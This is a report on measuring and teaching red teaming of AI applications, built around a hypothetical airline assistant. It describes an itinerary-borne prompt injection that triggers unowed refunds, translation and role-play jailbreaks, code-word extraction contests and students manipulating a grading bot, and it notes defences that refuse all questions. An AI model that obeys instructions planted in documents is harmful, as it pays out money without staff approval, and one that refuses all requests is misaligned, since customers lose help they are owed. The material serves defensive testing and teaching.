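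A testing tool's counting rules also affect the results it reports. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* leaves out attempts that end in an error. If 100 of 400 runs timed out and 12 succeeded, the success rate would be 4%, compared with 3% if all runs were counted. The product also counts an attack once no matter how many of its tries succeed, so an attack that works every time adds no more to the total than one that works once.

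### What an empty cell proves

Twelve of the airline's cells have only ten runs each, and many will probably show no successes. When a cell has no successes in *n* runs, statisticians usually set the upper bound on its success rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At that rate, *n* runs would produce no successes only 5% of the time.

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of missing a fault that works 2% of the time |
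|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 40 | 7% | 45% |
| 149 | 2% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.2% |

A cell with no successes in ten runs rules out an attack that works half the time, but not one that works one time in five. The airline's report should therefore give the upper bound on the success rate, not a green tick. Automatically computed intervals can also be misleading. *Depth, Not Breadth* notes that a common method, resampling the observed results, gives a range of 0% to 0% when there were no successes, because there are only failures to resample. The exact upper bound for the paper's own entries with no successes was 3.6%.

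Catching a fault that occurs in 2% of runs with 95% probability takes 149 runs, so the budget of 400 runs would cover two cells. Testing all 18 cells this way would take 2,682 runs, and checking them by hand at three minutes each would take about 134 hours. The team could do this many runs wherever a program checks the results, but not for false statements of policy, which somebody has to read.

The bounds in the table also hold only if the runs are independent. If the five tries of an attack always gave the same result, 40 runs would give no more information than eight, and the bound would be 31% instead of 7%. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two. Either way, it applies only to the kinds of attack that the team tried, and an attacker who thinks of a better one could succeed more often.

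The OWASP AI Exchange recommends that reports list untested threats, and it treats gaps in coverage as findings. The airline's report should include, next to the results, the cell the team removed, the six it merged and its reasons.

### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

Suppose a program asks the assistant 200 honest questions about bags, and a second model, acting as judge, flags 24 of the answers (12%) as contradicting the airline's rules. Some of those flags will be wrong, and the judge will have missed some bad answers.

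Two numbers describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it leaves alone. To estimate them, people label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Since the judge flags some answers correctly and others by mistake,

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

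true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. Of the 24 flags, about 15 are probably right and 9 are false alarms.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge as well as about the 200 answers. If people had labelled 100 bad and 100 good answers to measure the judge, the interval for the airline would run from about 0.4% to 15%. Nearly half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so the team would gain more from labelling extra good answers than extra bad ones. The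 paper's procedure starts with a small pilot, such as ten answers of each kind, and uses the results to decide which kind to label next.

The choice of judge can matter far more than this example suggests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small open models. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes. A language model that also assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers then read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. No one had checked the second judge against human labels in this setting, so 2.7% may be wrong too, but the 96.0% figure clearly does not measure how often the models gave harmful help.

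*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against people on a larger scale. Human readers labelled 6,642 replies from attacks on four open models, and four published judges agreed with them only slightly more often than chance. The sample was a hard one. To save effort, the researchers had people label only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The results are still bad news for anyone who trusts a flag without reading the reply, since people found only 1,437 of these flagged replies harmful, about 22%. (The paper gives the right counts but swaps the percentages.)

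Repeated tries also produce more false alarms. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. If its mistakes are independent, then over 50 tries it will flag at least one reply in 92% of cases, even when every reply is harmless. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on sampling many replies had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each case instead of stopping at the first. For the airline, a person should also read every flagged answer about bags, which takes little more than an hour for 24 answers.

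### Why rates from different studies rarely compare

Chouldechova and colleagues say success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities accurately. They illustrate the first condition with an imaginary medical trial that breaks it by comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They found the same problem in a well-known paper on jailbreaks. It reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which varied the model's sampling settings, and 31% for a rival that added an optimised string of characters. The first method had 392 tries at each prompt and the second had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

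They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 prompts from another study, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on the same model with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a jailbreak that does only slightly better than resending the prompt adds little.

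Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attack methods reversed when they changed the number of replies each could draw. A method that rewrites the request over several rounds beat a science-fiction template by 64% to 32% when it was allowed up to 25 replies and the template was allowed one. When each was allowed at most five, the template won by 66% to 16%. The second comparison also reduced the rewriting method's starting points from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

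The second condition fails when a judge makes different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But it gives one a failure rate of 46% and the other 60%, because it misses more failures in the first and raises more false alarms in the second. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference. The prompts can also be at fault. One study's list of "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, so a high failure rate on that list is weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

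Teaching material repeats such figures without their definitions. *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale*, the seventh module of the *AI Red Team Academy*, presents the Crucible study's 69.5% and 47.6% as the success rates of automated and manual attacks, but they are shares of challenges solved. The module puts them beside a different measure, a 97% rate for jailbreaks of smaller models within five turns.

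Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, accept that red teaming can be valuable without measurement, for finding examples of bad behaviour. The airline needs rates to decide what to fix first and to check whether the fix worked. It can do both by comparing its own results under the same conditions. It has much less reason to compare its 7.5% rate with a vendor's 3%.

### One finding, written out in full

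The schedule-desk attack from the test pass makes a good example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | A sentence in an uploaded itinerary makes the assistant pay a refund that the airline does not owe |
| Version | Test copy of assistant 3.2; the run log gives the exact model, temperature and system prompt |
| Starting state | New account for the invented passenger Ana, no stored notes, one booking on a flight that left on time |
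| Steps | Log in as Ana. Upload the attached itinerary, which states that the schedule desk has approved 200 dollars for a cancelled flight. Ask how many bags the ticket includes. Open the pretend ledger. |
| Evidence | Three ledger entries, the matching tool requests (each gives "schedule desk approval" as the reason), the transcripts and the file |
| Rate | 3 payments in 20 fresh chats, or 15% (95% interval: 3% to 38%), with the ledger as judge; no payments in 20 chats with the sentence removed |
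| Severity | High: the assistant pays without staff approval, any customer can upload a file, and the airline may not get the money back |
| Cause | The refund tool pays any request up to 200 dollars without checking the flight record or staff approvals |
| Owner | Head of payment software |
| Fix | The payment software refuses a refund unless the flight record or a staff approval supports it; until then, staff approve every refund in a chat with an upload |
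| Retest | Direct requests to the refund tool, then 149 runs of the attack and its variants, then the set of honest refund requests |

OWASP AI Exchange asks for both the steps and the observed rate. A developer who follows these steps once has about an 85% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. At a true rate of 15%, it takes 19 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one payment, so the tester should warn the developer in the finding that it may take that many.

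The cause of a finding matters more than the wording of the attack. Here the cause is a missing check in the payment software, which is the payment team's responsibility. Recording it as "the model accepted a false document" would be accurate but would send the finding to people who can't fix it. A named owner with a deadline is also more likely to act than "the AI team". Managers need only a sentence or two saying that anyone who can get a file into the chat can take up to 200 dollars at a time, and that the fix belongs in the payment software.

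### Grading severity

*Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale* teaches that a higher success rate makes a finding more critical, and describes a scan report that sorts its results that way. Suppose the airline's pass produced these three findings:

| Finding | Successes | Sensible grade |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant recites a system prompt that contains only a request for politeness and the public refund policy | 36 of 40 | Low |
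| The schedule-desk itinerary triggers a refund | 3 of 20 | High |
| The assistant shows Ana a passage from another passenger's medical certificate | 1 of 40 | Critical |

Sorting findings by success rate would put rare, high-impact ones near the bottom. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing these merely because testers seldom saw them. For agents, it ranks findings by how far the system can act on its own and whether the effect lasts into later sessions, can spread to other agents and can be undone.

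It also says that testers judging likelihood should assume attackers already know the attack, so anything that works from the chat box is likely to happen. For an indirect injection, likelihood depends on whether someone can get the text into a file or page unnoticed. If the airline's monitoring would also catch the schedule-desk refunds within minutes and staff could stop the payments, the team might reasonably lower the grade from high to medium, but it should test the alarm first.

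Organisations that want a numerical score for a software fault usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. OWASP is developing an extension for agents, AIVSS, and Huang (2026) announced its latest draft in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The security vendor Spektion says the calculation combines a CVSS score for a published fault with a score for the agent's risks, a multiplier for the threat and a factor for existing protections. OWASP intends the result to help an organisation decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

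The airline's missing refund check is a fault in its own software, so it has no published score, and the team would have to supply every input itself. A single number could then look more objective than it is. For one application, four grades with a written reason for each are probably enough.

### Repairing and retesting

The quickest fix would be to add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant never to pay refunds based on a document. That might work against this itinerary, but OWASP AI Exchange doesn't count a control that exists only in the system prompt as enforced against injection. A check in the payment software works regardless of what is written in the itinerary. The prompt line may still be worth adding, because it could keep the assistant from telling customers about refunds that the software then refuses.

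NeuralTrust describes the last phase of OWASP's manual as also having the team pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it. At the airline, this could be an alert whenever the assistant requests a refund and cites an approval that isn't in any staff record. The team could also run the alert over old logs to check whether anyone had tried the attack before the testers did.

To retest the repair, a tester first sends Ana's refund request directly to the tool, which should refuse it every time. The team then runs the full attack. Twenty runs without a payment would be weak evidence by themselves, because the upper bound on the attack's success rate would be 14%, close to the old rate. The 149 runs without a payment in the finding lower that bound to 2%. If the tool log still shows the assistant *requesting* refunds in, say, 15% of chats, the repair has protected the money but the model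 is still following the instructions in the itinerary, and the team should check what else a document could make it do.

Someone who knows how the new check works should also try to get around it. For example, a tester might use a booking for a cancelled flight on which the airline has already paid out. If the software checks only the flight record, it will pay again.

Testing a repair to the model or its instructions takes more runs, because these repairs usually reduce the failure rate without eliminating it. If a repair cuts the rate from 15% to 5%, the team needs about 140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the drop from luck. It should test the old version again alongside the new one, in case the provider has changed the rented model since the first test.

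Errors by a model judge can make such a comparison misleading. Suppose an airline rewrites its assistant's instructions on baggage, and the true share of wrong answers falls from 8% to 4%. The new answers quote the policy at length, and the judge marks more of the correct ones as wrong, so its specificity drops from 0.95 to 0.90. If the team corrects both results using the judge's old error rates, its estimate of the share of wrong answers rises from 8% to 9.6%, even though the rewrite worked.

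Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem in comparisons between models. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.53 on one model's biology answers but only 1.18 on another's, where random guessing would give 1. In one biology comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same figures gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. Lee and colleagues had shown that a team can reuse the figures if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's results suggest that a team should check this first, so the airline's staff should label a fresh sample of answers after every repair that changes how the assistant writes.

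### Keeping old faults from returning

After the repair, the schedule-desk test case becomes a regression test. *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale* recommends running such tests on a schedule, whenever the model is updated, and whenever a developer proposes a code change. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026), which draws on an assistant for clinical research staff, explains that testing only after code changes is not enough, because the assistant's behaviour can also change when the provider releases a new model or somebody edits the documents it searches. A new help page on cancelled flights should therefore trigger the airline's refund tests.

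Direct requests to the refund tool cost little to run and give the same result every time, so they can run with every code change. Attacks that go through the model cost more and their results vary, so the pass mark matters. In the Academy module's sample scan, one probe passes with 2 successful attacks in 20 and another fails with 3, although the module's example settings put the threshold at half. Two successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 32%. For refunds, the airline should count the test as failed after a single improper payment.

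For lesser faults, such as a reply that promises a refund but never requests one, a strict rule would produce constant alarms. If the fault usually appears in 5% of runs, it will appear three or more times in 20 runs about 8% of the time by chance. Thirty such tests would therefore produce two or three false alarms at every update, and the developers would soon ignore them. The program can instead repeat any suspicious test a hundred times before it alerts anyone.

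Every repair also needs a test on honest customers, which OWASP AI Exchange calls positive testing. The airline's team runs the same 200 refund requests before and after the repair, all from invented passengers who are owed money. If the assistant wrongly refuses 4 before the repair and 14 after, the wrongful refusal rate rises from 2% to 7%. At 300 such requests a day, about 15 more passengers would be wrongly refused each day, which could easily cost the airline more than the attack did.

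The team should read those refusals, because the cause may be simple. The flight record might take an hour to show a cancellation, so the new check turns away everyone who asks from the departure gate. The payment software could hold such requests and check them again an hour later. If the test finds no refusals, the team should be as cautious as it is when the attack tests find nothing, since the true refusal rate could still be as high as 7% after 40 honest requests without a refusal.

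## Does the training produce better testers, and does the testing produce safer applications?

These two questions need separate answers. Suppose the airline sends four developers on a course, and their next round of testing finds twice as many faults. They may have become better testers, or version 3.3 of the assistant may have more faults than version 3.2. Even if they did improve, the application is no safer until somebody fixes the faults they found.

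### What evaluations of courses have measured

A convincing evaluation would work like a medical trial. The airline could plant faults in a copy of its assistant and choose half its trainees at random to take the course while the others waited. Everyone would then test the copy, and a marker who didn't know who had taken the course would score the reports. No such trial seems to have been published for courses in attacking language model applications, although a small classroom study would be easy to overlook. The available evaluations compare students before and after a course, mostly by asking them questions.

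A trial would also need many more people than a typical class has. If untrained testers find a given fault 40% of the time and trained ones 60%, the trial needs about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several faults would reduce that number. Some trainees should get a copy of the application without planted faults, to check whether the course merely teaches people to report more.

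The study closest to a red-teaming course is Heverin's *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom*. In autumn 2025 he taught prompt injection to 12 students at a girls' school in Pennsylvania. After a demonstration, they spent several weeks attacking a range of models and recording the results. Their average confidence that they could test a prompt injection rose from 1.08 to 4.75, apparently on a five-point scale.

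With 12 students, an average of 1.08 means that eleven chose the lowest answer and one chose the next, so almost any introduction to the subject would have raised the average. Heverin taught the class himself and accepts that this may have influenced some of the students' reflections.

The prompts that the students wrote are better evidence. At first they asked directly for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. Later, one student posed as a grandmother who had heard the word from a technician, and another put the request between a brownie recipe and the icing. The later prompts are clearly more inventive, and Heverin says such strategies worked, but he doesn't compare the success rates of early and late attempts. By Willison's definitions, both of these later prompts are jailbreaks because they target the model's safety training, so a student could become very good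 at writing them without considering who can edit a help page.

In a much larger study of awareness, *Thinking Before Prompting*, Nizamani, Donekal Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) asked 244 computing students at Virginia Tech to name the security concerns around language models, before and after a course that discussed them. Prompt injection and invented answers came up only in the second survey, and fewer students said they didn't know. The study had no comparison class, so some of the change may have come from the news or from other courses that term.

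Nizamani and colleagues counted the topics students mentioned but did not check whether the answers were correct. One student who had learned to name prompt injection also wrote that being open source makes models vulnerable to cyberattacks, which is at best partly true. They conclude that students gained awareness and vocabulary, and they make no claim about testing skill.

People can know about a risk and still do nothing about it. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) studied this gap with Bifröst, a system that gives students a coding assistant set up to write insecure code. *Supporting Students in Navigating LLM Generated Insecure Code* reports that 61 students who used it in class proved vulnerable to the insecure code, and that a later survey of 21 students indicated more scepticism. The survey was small and again measured an attitude, but the exercise recorded what students did. A red-teaming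 course could also record behaviour. A month after the course, the airline could ask its developers to review a plan for partner-edited help pages, without mentioning security, and count how many ask what a partner could write there.

### What games and contests show about skill

Online games have produced far more data than classrooms. For *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2024) collected over 563,000 prompt injection attacks and 118,000 defences from players of one game. They built the dataset to help researchers study the attacks, but its size is not evidence that the players improved.

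Even a rising success rate would be weak evidence of learning, because players who keep failing tend to leave. Suppose 60 players succeed in 10% of their attempts and 40 succeed in 50%. If they all make the same number of attempts, the average is 26%. If the weaker 60 then quit, the average rises to 50%, although nobody has learned anything. To measure learning, researchers would have to follow the same players over time on targets of similar difficulty.

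*The Command Paradox*, a self-published analysis of a class contest, shows how little one can learn about a person from their score. In November 2025, 785 data science students at IIT Madras, an Indian technical university, each had to write two prompts of at most 100 characters, one to protect a code word and one to extract it. A small model ran 732 attacks against 730 defences, and the word leaked in 3.3% of the encounters. The article's counts are more useful than its explanations, because it contradicts itself in places. For example, it says that commands weakened defences, but its figures show fewer leaks from defences with more commands.

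Students who copied an attack from a classmate succeeded in 7.6% of encounters, compared with 3.1% for those who wrote their own. Two entries with identical wording scored 33.0% and 32.6%. The contest was therefore a fairly reliable test of prompts, but a student could score well by copying a classmate's strong attack. Most of the original attacks hardly worked, while the 15 best attacks, about 2% of the total, accounted for roughly a quarter of all successes. An employer would learn little from the ranking about who could find the first attack on a new product. Recognising a good attack is still a useful skill, though, and working testers borrow from each other all the time.

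Results for whole groups have a similar problem. Learn Prompting advertises its masterclass with *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study described earlier in which human testers from its HackAPrompt community broke all 40 challenges. Two people from HackAPrompt co-wrote the study with researchers from several AI companies and universities, so the result does not depend on the seller's word alone. But it measures what a community could do together. If 50 people each had a 10% chance of breaking a challenge, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. The airline might hire only one graduate of the course, so it would care about the 10%. The result also doesn't show that the course made anyone in the community a better tester.

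It is even harder to establish whether contest skill carries over to real products. The best attack in the IIT Madras contest, which asked for a short story about "that phrase" with the phrase at the end, broke 60.7% of the defences. A similar attack might extract text from the airline's system prompt, but it would not bypass a refund limit enforced in ordinary code.

Exercises built around a small application probably come closer. In OpenAI's *The assignment was to hack the grader*, an instructor, Dr. Bent, describes students who tried to talk a grading bot into giving them higher marks. Some asked it to take on a different role, and others submitted a grade as a calculation that added up to more. The calculation attacks how this particular application handles grades, so the student who thought of it had to study the product. Dr. Bent reports that students said the exercise helped them think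 like a hacker. Finding out whether they were right would require a test on a second, unfamiliar application.

### How practitioners came to the work, and what they miss

Many people who do this work had little chance to take a course first. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science. Six had about two years of red-teaming experience, seven had one year, and many had only a few months. One came to it through a research competition, and another became interested after seeing Reddit users share answers that ChatGPT should have refused.

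Their earlier training shaped what they looked for. Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts, and judged their work by success rate and coverage. The other two, who came from language processing, treated it as detecting offensive or contradictory text. Nineteen studied only single messages, so they could not have found an attack that builds up over ten turns. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

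People who reused an existing collection usually also adopted its definition of harm. One participant noticed that a widely used set with more than 100 harmful actions mostly reworded the same few. Another, who was building a collection about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. These choices limit what a test can find. The airline could run thousands of prompts about bombs and hate speech and never discover that its assistant gives dangerous advice about wheelchair batteries. One interviewee avoided this by asking what the application was for before choosing prompts.

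The sample limits what these interviews can show about application testing. The researchers left out work on security exploits, and only three of the 16 people they invited from industry took part. A penetration tester who attacks refund tools may have different blind spots. But the interviews do suggest that a course for people like these could add long conversations, harms specific to one product, and practice working with someone who knows the subject.

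### Does testing make an application safer?

Rounds of testing do find real faults, as Microsoft's cases showed. But Majumdar and colleagues report that researchers are concerned that red teaming may sometimes be more for show than for protection, because the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for assessing it. In their view, an exercise is for show when the organisation has no process for tracking and ranking the findings, fixing the faults, and checking that the fixes cause no new problems.

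The airline could easily put on such a performance by paying for 400 runs, announcing that its assistant had "passed red teaming", and leaving the refund tool unchanged. Customers would have no way of telling. Managers might do this without intending to deceive anyone, because a thick report looks like progress and the payment team has other work.

A team can leave evidence that an outsider could check. In the schedule-desk case, an auditor could read the attack steps, repeat them on the old version, see the change in the payment software and confirm that the new version blocks the refund. This evidence would be hard to fake, and it would prove that the testing led to the removal of at least one fault, but not that passengers are safer overall, because attackers may use a route that nobody tested.

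To measure the overall effect, the airline would have to look at what happens to real customers. This is feasible for common failures. If a test pass leads to repairs that cut the share of wrong answers about baggage from 8% to 4%, the airline would have to check about 550 baggage answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Successful attacks are probably too rare for this. Suppose the airline discovers three fraudulent refunds in the year before the test pass and one in the year after. If the risk had stayed the same, at least three of the four would still fall in the first year about 31% of the time.

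Comparing companies that test with companies that don't would be misleading too, because those that test probably keep better logs and so report more incidents. They may also have better developers, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

The choice of attacks also affects how much protection testing provides. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. A team that tests only elaborate jailbreaks could miss simpler problems, such as a customer asking twice for the same refund.

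### Four objections to the curricula

A course built on a risk list goes out of date quickly. OWASP reordered its main list in August 2026, but a certificate earned in July doesn't expire as a result. The reasons attacks work change more slowly than the list. A tester who understands how a help page gets into the context window can work with either edition, while one who memorised the codes has to relearn them. Old attacks are also still somewhat useful. Learn Prompting reports that reused jailbreaks succeeded about 20% of the time in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which is low for an attacker who can adapt but serious for a defender. A course can therefore keep its old attacks as long as it also teaches students to change them.

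Good evidence supports the complaint that flags reward tricks over judgement. In the IIT Madras contest, the ten defences that never leaked included several that gave the same refusal to everything, such as "Sorry User". This was a sensible strategy because the scoring didn't count usefulness. An airline assistant with such a defence would be secure but unable to answer customers' questions about baggage allowances.

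Better scoring can fix much of this. The contest could multiply the share of attacks that a defence stops by the share of honest questions that it answers, so a defence that always refuses would score zero. Defences meant to be helpful as well as confidential leaked in 8.6% of encounters, so one that also answered 95% of honest questions would score 87%. A written report serves a similar purpose for attackers. Majumdar and colleagues go further and reject the hunt for "gotcha" flags as the purpose of red teaming. They want the whole team to ask what it did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real use. Answers to that question are hard to score automatically, which is probably one reason course designers prefer flags.

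Providers often sell both the course and the tool, or teach with a product they hope students will use at work. This has some advantages, since the people who built a scanner know its weaknesses and many of the tools are free. A student can reduce the bias toward the provider's product by repeating one exercise with a competitor's tool, which also shows how much of the lesson was about attacks and how much was about the product's interface. The conflict of interest matters more for the evidence on whether the courses work. Providers are in the best position to run a controlled trial, because they have the students and the labs, but a trial could show that an expensive course makes no difference. An employer that trains hundreds of people has a better reason to pay for a trial.

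The last objection is that security topics crowd out languages other than English and harm to users. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing is still in English, and that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked a model whether long use of a mobile phone would harm his eyesight. The English answer was a harsh warning that it would ruin his vision, while the Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged him to carry on. A translated test set would also miss a problem that another interviewee pointed out, which is that a reply can be correct in Korean and still sound strange because it follows English habits of conversation.

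Some organisations bring in other people to deal with this. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) introduced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July. EXTRA works with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify emerging risks. This is a sensible response, but Microsoft's description of EXTRA's aims doesn't show how many faults it finds. EXTRA also concentrates on frontier AI systems, so it won't check what the airline's assistant tells passengers in Tagalog.

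Research teams already often use subject experts as testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists nine earlier studies of manual red teaming that used subject experts, four that used expert red teamers and two that used crowdworkers. Testing for harm to users is also a recognised part of the job in some places. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China, and excluded two who tested AI for textile factories because their work concerned faulty cloth rather than harm to users.

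The objection is therefore stronger against the courses than against the whole field. A course can't teach a security analyst Tagalog, but it could include an exercise in which the analyst plans a test with a Tagalog speaker and asks them to judge the replies. The airline already employs people in its call centres who could do this.

### The strain on testers

Some testers spend their days reading threats, abuse and descriptions of violence, and trying to produce more of them. Majumdar and colleagues warn that both the harmful content and the habit of thinking like an attacker can affect testers psychologically, making them less productive or harming them. They mention these effects briefly and give no figures for how common they are.

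Most of the airline's testers would be at low risk, since they read about refunds and luggage. The person who checks whether the assistant will write abusive letters to passengers would be at higher risk. Automation may make that job harder, because a program can produce thousands of hostile replies overnight, and people have to sort them when automated judges are unreliable. In the comparison of judges described earlier, human readers had to label thousands of such replies.

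None of the eleven programmes compared earlier lists this strain as a topic, although instructors may raise it in class. Lab exercises also tend not to expose students to it, because the flag they try to capture is usually a harmless piece of text, so a student can finish a course with high marks and first encounter the worst material at work.

A course could spend an hour on how to limit testers' exposure to unpleasant content. Code words and pretend ledgers let them check many attacks without producing any. When a test requires the content itself, the airline could let testers decline particular subjects, limit the hours they spend on them, and have them read only as much of each reply as they need to score it. It should settle this in the rules of engagement before the pass begins, so that testers can ask to avoid a subject then and don't have to explain why in the middle of the work.
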